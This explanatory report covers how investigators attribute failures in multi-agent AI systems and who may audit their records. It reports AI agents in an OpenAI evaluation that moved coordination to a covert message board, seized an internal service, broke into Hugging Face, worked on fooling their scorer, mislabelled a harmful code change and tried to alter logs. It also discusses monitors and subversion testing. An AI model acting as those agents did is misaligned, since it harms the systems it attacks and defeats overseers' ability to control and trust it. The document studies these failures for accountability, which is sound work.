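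The searching agent was more accurate with fuller records. When it had only the outputs, its accuracy fell from 66% to 54% at identifying the agent at fault and from 30% to 17% at identifying the step. Removing only the inputs lowered step accuracy to 19%, and removing only the configuration and design information lowered it to 23%. Chen and colleagues conclude that finding the step depends more on full records, because full records raised step accuracy by 76% and agent accuracy by only 22%. Those gains are relative, and in percentage points they are nearly the same, at 13 for the step and 12 for the agent.

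These scores are too low to treat a method's answer as a verdict, since even the best method picks the wrong step two times out of three. But the scores may understate how useful the methods are, because the experts often disagreed about the step at first, and a method gets no credit for choosing a step that a reasonable expert might also have chosen. An investigator could reasonably use such a method to decide which part of a long record to read first.

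### Causal graphs

An investigator can narrow the search by drawing a causal graph of the run. Each step is a node, and an arrow from one step to another means that changing the first could have changed the second. The investigator follows the arrows backwards from the failure and rules out any step they don't lead to, because it could not have contributed.

In the bridge example, the arrows lead from the false sentence back to the checker's approval, then to the researcher's note and the source. If the researcher had also looked up the bridge's length, investigators could use the graph to rule out that step when tracing the wrong year.

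To draw the arrows in a provenance graph, the investigator has to know what each agent received, which is another reason records of outputs alone are inadequate. The graph shows which earlier steps could have caused an error, because a step can influence a later one only if information passes between them. But agents often receive the entire conversation so far, so almost every earlier step is a possible cause and the graph rules out very few.

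### Counterfactual replay

The investigator can test a suspected cause by changing it and running the rest of the task again. If the run now succeeds, the changed step probably mattered. A single replay proves little, so the investigator has to compare two success rates:

Δ = Pr(success | step corrected) − Pr(success | step unchanged).

The second term is necessary because an unchanged run may succeed by luck when replayed. Suppose a run succeeds in 8 of 10 replays with the correction and in 3 of 10 without it. Even if the correction made no difference, a gap this large would appear about 7% of the time.

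The investigator has to limit each correction to what the agent should have done at that step with the information it had. Replacing the writer's false sentence with a true one always produces a correct history, but that doesn't show the writer was at fault. In the bridge example, the fair correction is for the checker to compare 1932 with the source and reject it.

In TraceElephant, replay improved step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%, which Chen and colleagues describe as a 10% gain. Replay found the faulty step in only about six more of the 220 failures, and it barely helped identify the agent at fault. It also requires the original model, tools and data, which an investigator may no longer have.

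### Failures with joint causes

Replaying a run with one change at a time can mislead an investigator when several agents contributed to a failure. Suppose the history of the bridge contains two errors from different agents, and either is enough to make a reviewer reject it. Correcting only one error leaves the other, so the history still fails. Each replay therefore makes the agent it tests look blameless, even though both were at fault.

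Suppose the pipeline has two checkers and both approve the wrong year. If either had objected, the run would have succeeded, so replay implicates both. To single out one, investigators would need another rule, such as blaming the last agent that could have prevented the failure.

Testing changes in pairs can reveal the first kind of case, but the number of tests grows quickly. A 50-step run allows 50 single changes and 1,225 pairs, and the investigator would have to replay each pair several times.

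When agents jointly cause a failure, Nian and colleagues propose that the investigator identify a subgraph, meaning the agents involved and the links between them, instead of a single chain of responsibility. This seems more accurate than naming one agent, but it is harder to score. Who&When and TraceElephant both label one agent and one step per failure, so they can't measure how well a method handles joint causes.

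### Recovering responsibility without logs

Sometimes the investigator has only the finished text. An operator may have pasted the agents' output into an email or a ticketing system that doesn't keep track of which agent wrote what, or several companies may each hold part of the log.

Nian and colleagues tested a method called implicit execution tracing. While an agent writes, the system slightly shifts its word choice according to that agent's secret key. An investigator who holds the keys later moves a window along the finished text, scores each stretch against every key, and looks for places where the best-matching key changes.

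The tests used pipelines of four to six agents arranged in a chain, a star or a tree. The method assigned 82–87% of tokens to the right agent. The passages it marked overlapped the true ones by 81–84%, measured as the text in both divided by the text in either. It also recovered most of the order in which one agent's text followed another's, with a similarity of 0.91–0.95.

The method did much worse in a harsher test that removed every agent identifier, attributing 21.5–24.5% correctly, compared with 0–4.2% for other methods. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time with four agents and 17% with six, so if this figure measures the same thing as the first, it is no better than chance. But the other methods scored well below chance, which suggests that this test used a stricter measure.

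The method has other limits even when it works. The operator has to install it before the run and control how the models choose their words. It identifies which agent wrote a passage, but not which agent called a tool or gave instructions to another. If one agent rewrites another's paragraph, the result will presumably carry the second agent's pattern and no longer show where the idea came from. Nian and colleagues don't claim that the method can check compliance with a policy or repair an altered log, and they regard it as a fallback rather than a substitute for good records.

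### Connecting OpenAI's agents to the Hugging Face intrusion

The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face tested all of this at a much larger scale. Hugging Face has published an account, as have the company whose agents were responsible and outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research. Before anyone could ask which agent was at fault, someone had to find out whose agents they were. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report.

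| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | After an alert, OpenAI's responders find agents in a security evaluation using an internal software service as a message board. They advise that stopping the run is not required. |
| 5 July | After a second alert, responders find that agents have taken control of the service, and take it offline. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the evaluations. |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board. |
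| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion. |
| 19 July | An alert reveals other suspicious activity by agents on OpenAI's own systems. |
| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face find that their evidence matches. |

It took nine days from the first break-in to connect the agents to the attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that an autonomous agent system carried out the attack, but that the company did not know which model the system used. The day after the disclosure, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected its data.

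Investigators made the connection through three matching details. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the address of OpenAI's internal software service and the same outside storage account. Because the two companies had gathered their evidence separately, the matches together made a strong case. But OpenAI started looking because of the alert on 19 July, which at first had no apparent connection to Hugging Face. Without that alert, investigators might have taken longer to find the link.

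### The surviving records

Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 attacker actions. Its staff used AI agents to build a timeline, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys, which they say took hours instead of days. Commercial models refused the work because the log was full of attack commands, so the company ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a later Hugging Face timeline that groups the recovered actions into about 6,280 clusters. Investigators rebuilt the actions from logs the attackers had left on a code sandbox, a rented environment for running programs.

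The outside investigators had records from OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR researchers and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI. They received a copy of the message board, which had 1.2 million entries. Most were fragments of files, because agents had split each file into hundreds or thousands of pieces to post it. The investigators identified about 6,000 files and 63,000 separate messages. They also had about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents, including their written reasoning, and many ran to millions of tokens.

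The investigators checked the board's messages against the transcripts. They drew 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the moment when an agent wrote each one. They found the exact action for 93 and a likely author for six more, and could not trace one. METR concludes that the agents in its transcripts produced well over 95% of the board's activity. Only a bit over 90% of that activity appears in the transcripts, because some transcripts end early and others lost stretches when an agent's computing environment reset.

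An earlier version of this test had shown that the investigators were missing many relevant transcripts. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample of messages about the attack, it could trace only 25% of them to those transcripts. It then used a simpler rule, including any agent in the evaluation whose transcript mentioned the board, and provided almost 1,200 transcripts. Without the message board, the investigators would have found it much harder to discover how incomplete their first set was.

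The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate them. They looked for moments when an agent happened to see the real time, for example by asking its computer for the date. If that happened at positions a and b in a transcript, they estimated the time of an action at position k between them as

t_k ≈ t_a + (k − a)(t_b − t_a)/(b − a).

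They tested this by hiding about 139,000 known times and estimating each from its neighbours. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes. The test over-represents stretches with many known times. Estimates near the start or end of a transcript could be hours off, which matters if the investigator needs to know which of two agents acted first.

### Investigators that rely on AI agents

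The three investigators had too much text to read in six days, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol search every transcript for twelve kinds of behaviour, then read selected passages themselves. They used about $400,000 of computing credits from OpenAI. The estimate that about 700 agents joined the attack comes from one of these searches.

The analysing agents produced more than a thousand pages and made errors that took some time to find. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an attacking agent gave a harmful code change an innocent description, and the analysing agent's summary did not make clear that the description was deceptive.

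GPT-5.6 Sol itself made up about 5% of the agents in the incident. METR noticed no lies in the model's analysis but is not confident that it would have detected them. The most reliable findings are therefore those that someone could check in another way, such as the traced messages. Counts that rest only on the model's classifications, including the figure of 700, are less certain.

### What the agents' reasoning added

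The agents' written reasoning led METR to a different explanation of the attack. Hugging Face's investigators, who could see only actions, believed that the agents wanted to steal solutions to their evaluation tasks. METR concludes that most of the agents wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. Many were sure that their task was impossible, so they had little hope of finding a solution to steal. Agents also wrote that the attack was outside their task but joined anyway, partly to help the others. Stated reasons can be incomplete, but many agents gave learning about the scorer as their motive, and this fitted their work on ways to fool it.

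Investigators also used agents' reasoning to work out who had assigned work to whom, sometimes from little evidence. After finding Hugging Face credentials, agent 38148c wrote that it needed to "report to MARB". METR infers that an agent named MARB051 had probably assigned the search, but says it isn't certain.

The investigators also traced the work of 30 randomly sampled agents and found that nine had received assignments that originated with one especially active coordinator. The sample was small, so the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 49%. This coordinator sent some assignments during the attack but was not a main organiser, so anyone who counted assignments to find the agent at fault would have picked the wrong one.

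### No single culprit

The definition of a decisive step gives no clear answer here. On 9 July, the agent that founded the message board suggested that others look for Hugging Face credentials. On 10 July, 38148c found some, and the next morning it obtained the first files from Hugging Face's servers. Another agent repeated this and posted the method, and hundreds joined in. That afternoon, an agent called JAN183411 gained much deeper access. Each of these steps contributed, but so many agents were working on the same problem that another might have taken the same step a little later.

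People contributed too. An estimated 30–40% of the evaluation's tasks could not be solved as specified, and METR reports that the agents that began looking for ways to cheat were usually those with impossible tasks. Chen and colleagues define an error as recoverable as long as someone responsible for catching it still can. By that definition, part of the fault could lie with the decision on 27 June not to stop the run, or with the decision to resume on 7 July before OpenAI's response leaders understood the message board's significance. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

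### What stayed unresolved

The investigators do not know why a large share of the agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. They suspect an outside process ended the runs. They also cannot say what those agents would have done next.

They cannot fully vouch for the records either. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained enough control of the service to edit or delete messages. METR saw failed attempts to edit or delete them and considers significant changes to the board unlikely. The faked tool calls it found were small, obvious tests, but it might have missed more skilful fakes. Some agents also exchanged files through other services, which the copy doesn't cover.

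Replay could have tested whether the attack depended on 38148c's discovery or on the impossible tasks. But about 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI deactivated after the incident. The outside investigators could not run it, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either.

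## Who may examine the records, and under what rules

METR and Redwood Research could investigate the Hugging Face intrusion because OpenAI invited them and supplied its records. Outside auditors have no general right to such records, so they need an invitation, a contract or a law, and the terms of access limit what they can find.

### Independence, criteria and evidence

Zhao takes the requirements for suitable criteria and obtainable evidence from ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work other than audits of past financial statements. An auditor applies them before accepting an engagement. If the auditor learns then that a gateway's March log no longer exists, they should narrow the claim or turn down the work.

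Professional auditors must also be independent of the organisation they examine, a requirement that Zhao's method leaves aside. A company's own audit team can help improve a system, but Verma and colleagues report that outsiders don't regard internal audits as credible, partly because companies rarely publish the results. Even an independent auditor still needs records that are independent.

### What outputs, logs and inside access reveal

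An auditor who can only send requests and read replies needs little cooperation, and one bad reply can disprove a claim such as "our agent never discloses a diagnosis". But these tests don't show what the agent did before the test, and they miss messages between agents, where El Yagoubi and colleagues found more leaks than in final outputs. Test results also transfer poorly to other settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that moving from a single model to a multi-agent system introduces many more sources of variation in the result.

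An auditor can use logs to learn what happened in a particular month, though their reliability depends on who wrote them. An auditor who also has access to the model, the source code and the staff can investigate why it happened. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes METR's proposed method for investigating incidents, which combines transcripts, staff interviews and a study of the training conditions that may have encouraged the behaviour.

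In the constructed loan pipeline, an auditor would learn nothing about the vendor from the decision letters. The gateway's log contains the message with the diagnosis. To learn why the reader agent could write to the vendor, the auditor would need the agent's configuration and probably a conversation with the engineers. If the operator had kept no log in March, giving the auditor inside access in October would not make up for the missing record.

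### The EU's logging and retention duties

The logging duties in the EU's AI Act apply to high-risk systems, including those that assess individuals' creditworthiness. According to Zhao, a 2026 amendment moved the start of these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for the regulated products in Annex I.

Article 12 requires that a high-risk system be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, monitor the system after it goes on the market and supervise its operation. As adopted in 2024, the article lists minimum fields only for remote biometric identification. For other systems, it doesn't specify whether the log must include a message's recipient, who should write the log, or whether anyone outside the operator must hold a copy. A lender could therefore probably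 comply with Article 12 and still have logs from which no one could determine whether its claim about medical information is true.

Article 19 requires the provider, the company that developed the system or had it developed, to keep the logs for a period suited to the system's purpose. The minimum is six months, unless another law, particularly a data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26(6) places the same duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. A lender that kept its March logs for only six months could have deleted them before an auditor arrived in October, although financial law may require it to keep them longer.

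Both articles cover only logs under the company's control. In the loan example, the vendor would keep the scorer's logs and the lender would keep its own, but neither article would require them to share those logs.

The Act gives public authorities access to a provider's logs on a reasoned request, but it gives no such right to an auditor hired by a customer. It also requires an assessment before a high-risk system goes on the market. Verma and colleagues say that outside organisations called notified bodies carry out this assessment for a wide range of uses, but the Act's text is narrower and lets providers of credit-scoring systems assess their own systems. An assessment before launch can't show what an agent sent to a vendor afterwards.

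### Draft standards and US measures

Technical standards could specify what Article 12 leaves open. Zhao reports that the international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, reached its current final-draft stage on 28 August 2026, and that the European draft, prEN 18229-1, was still awaiting approval on 29 September. Zhao could not read either text, so it is unclear whether they specify who should write a log as well as what it should contain.

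Srinivasan reports in a Berkeley Technology Law Journal post that the US standards agency NIST announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. A NIST concept paper discusses how existing identity standards could be adapted to agents. The agency released its ten principles in October. Its July draft on AI documentation covers datasets and models but leaves whole systems to future work. Zhao points out that operators therefore have no standard field for documenting an approval step.

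Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits, and California's AB 1405 provides for a register of auditors. Annual audits would work badly with a six-month retention period, because an auditor who arrived in January might find no logs from before the previous July.

### When no party holds all the records

Reid and colleagues use the term "broken attribution chain" for cases where several organisations' agents interact and nobody can join their records afterwards. They recommend that the organisations agree in advance on a shared way of identifying agents, a tamper-evident log that all of them trust, and a signature by each organisation on the record of its own agents' actions. The signature stops an organisation from later presenting a different version of the record but, as they acknowledge, doesn't prove that a recorded action happened.

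This works only among organisations that share an agreement. On the open internet, no one has authority to issue identities to every agent, and a company can't compel an unknown counterparty to hand over its logs. Even the lender, which has a contract with its vendor, would need a clause letting its auditor see the vendor's records.

Srinivasan writes that since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously. But if three companies' agents caused the harm together, the law doesn't specify how to divide the blame. Without a record of each handoff, the injured person may be unable to show which company was at fault.

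Srinivasan proposes that regulators require such a record, listing the agent, its instructions, its output and its developer. She also suggests presuming that the developer of the coordinating agent bears primary responsibility unless it can show otherwise. This would give that developer a strong reason to demand records from the other developers, though it might also have to pay because a vendor lost a log.

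### The privacy objection

The records that let an auditor trace a task across companies also let others track the person who requested it. Flanagan raised this concern after the IETF's November 2026 meeting, which included a session on the proposed audit architecture. She compares someone who visits several airline websites with someone who tells an agent to find a flight. The instruction might mention a medical condition, a price limit and a job interview that the person is keeping from their employer. A trace of the whole task could contain all of this, although the airline needs very little of it.

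Flanagan is particularly worried about identifiers that let different services link one person's activities. Even if an identifier names only the agent, the information exchanged to establish trust may reveal the user. People who use agents to manage an illness, look for housing or cope with a disability would be especially exposed.

The loan example has a similar problem. To check that no medical information reached the vendor, the auditor has to compare the vendor's messages with 30 applicants' medical notes. This shows the notes to another person, and the applicants never chose to use an agent. Any copies the auditor keeps could also be stolen. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys and later probed its systems, although it believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

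### Reducing what the records reveal

The most direct remedy is to collect less. Zhao recommends that an independent writer, such as a gateway, keep only the fields the decision rule needs, with limits on who can read them and for how long. An operator that has already decided on its claim knows which fields those are. But nobody can later use the record to answer a question the operator didn't foresee. METR's explanation of the Hugging Face attack relied on the agents' written reasoning, which few operators would have listed as necessary evidence.

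Hashed fields let an auditor compare text without reading it. For example, the lender's policy D-3 forbids sending eight or more consecutive words from a medical note. The lender's security team could calculate a keyed hash, a fingerprint that nobody can reproduce without a secret key, of every run of eight words in the notes and in the outgoing messages. If N and M are the two sets of hashes, the auditor looks for

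N ∩ M ≠ ∅.

Unless two hashes collide by accident, any match means that a message copied eight words from a note. The auditor can check for matches without seeing either text, but has to trust the team that calculated the hashes. Changing one word in every eight would defeat the test, and the auditor couldn't notice the paraphrase without the text.

With selective disclosure, the operator reveals only some entries or fields and proves, for example with a Merkle tree, that they belong to the log. The auditor can't find violations in the hidden parts. If the auditor opened 60 of the gateway's 403 messages at random, the chance of finding the one with the diagnosis would be about 15%. Revealing every message's recipient and grant but hiding its content would support a claim about who received the messages, but not about what they contained.

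To make linking harder, an operator can give each service a different identifier for the same person and keep the table that connects them. Reid and colleagues suggest a similar approach for content, in which the agent works with placeholders such as a customer number, and separate software inserts the real values that the recipient is allowed to see. When identifiers differ between services, an auditor who has only the services' logs cannot follow one person's task from start to finish, and neither can anyone else if the operator loses the table.

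Retention limits protect people from misuse of old logs, but they also make it impossible to reconstruct incidents discovered after the limit. The operator can reduce this loss by keeping a hash of the deleted content, but the hash helps only if someone else, such as the vendor, still has a copy to compare with it.

### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place independent evaluators inside the company with access comparable to an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match this. Later that month, the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that includes work with an outside auditor or evaluator. Around the same time, METR and others were already negotiating the details that determine whether such access is useful, such as what evaluators may open and what they may publish.

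Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that six METR employees began work at Anthropic in October. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November, which the blogger thezvi describes in detail in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Developer and evaluator | Agreed work | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, METR | Six staff with access close to that of Anthropic's own risk evaluators | No customer data, privileged legal exchanges or, usually, model architecture; Anthropic cannot veto publication but can require redactions in narrow categories fixed beforehand |
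| OpenAI, Apollo Research | Six staff for four months, studying whether models could covertly work against their developers | Two public reports; OpenAI may request redaction of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| OpenAI, METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| OpenAI, Transluce | Six weeks on the quality and coverage of alignment tests | No public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
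| OpenAI, Goodfire | Analysis of models' internal workings during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published findings |

Anthropic's agreement comes closer to what the two companies promised. According to thezvi, OpenAI's evaluators have no access to its internal chat system and can speak only to certain staff, and none of them will check whether the company follows its own safety rules. Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

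Some staff may also be afraid to talk. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for mishandling sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them say they were dismissed for their contact with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes.

The evaluators' independence varies too. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay the firm directly. Companies also pay their financial auditors, so payment alone need not disqualify Accenture. The larger concern is that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer.

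According to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR takes no payment for its assessments but accepts free access to models. It also needs the developer's permission to return. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, and whom the banks can't dismiss, but it concedes that the comparison is imperfect.

Outside evaluators have completed some work on developers' internal agents. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than earlier outside evaluators had. METR staff also spent three weeks testing Anthropic's internal monitoring of its agents, and a METR employee and a Redwood employee later did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. METR's list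 of publications up to 5 November includes two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report, but nothing labelled as the embedded team's work.

The vulnerabilities at OpenAI affect Apollo's assessment of the claim that models "have not attempted subversion during internal use", one of several it will assess. OpenAI has agreed to show Apollo its monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged. One confirmed attempt would contradict the claim. To support the claim, Apollo would have to show that the monitors would have caught every attempt, including any that exploited weaknesses like those the testers found.
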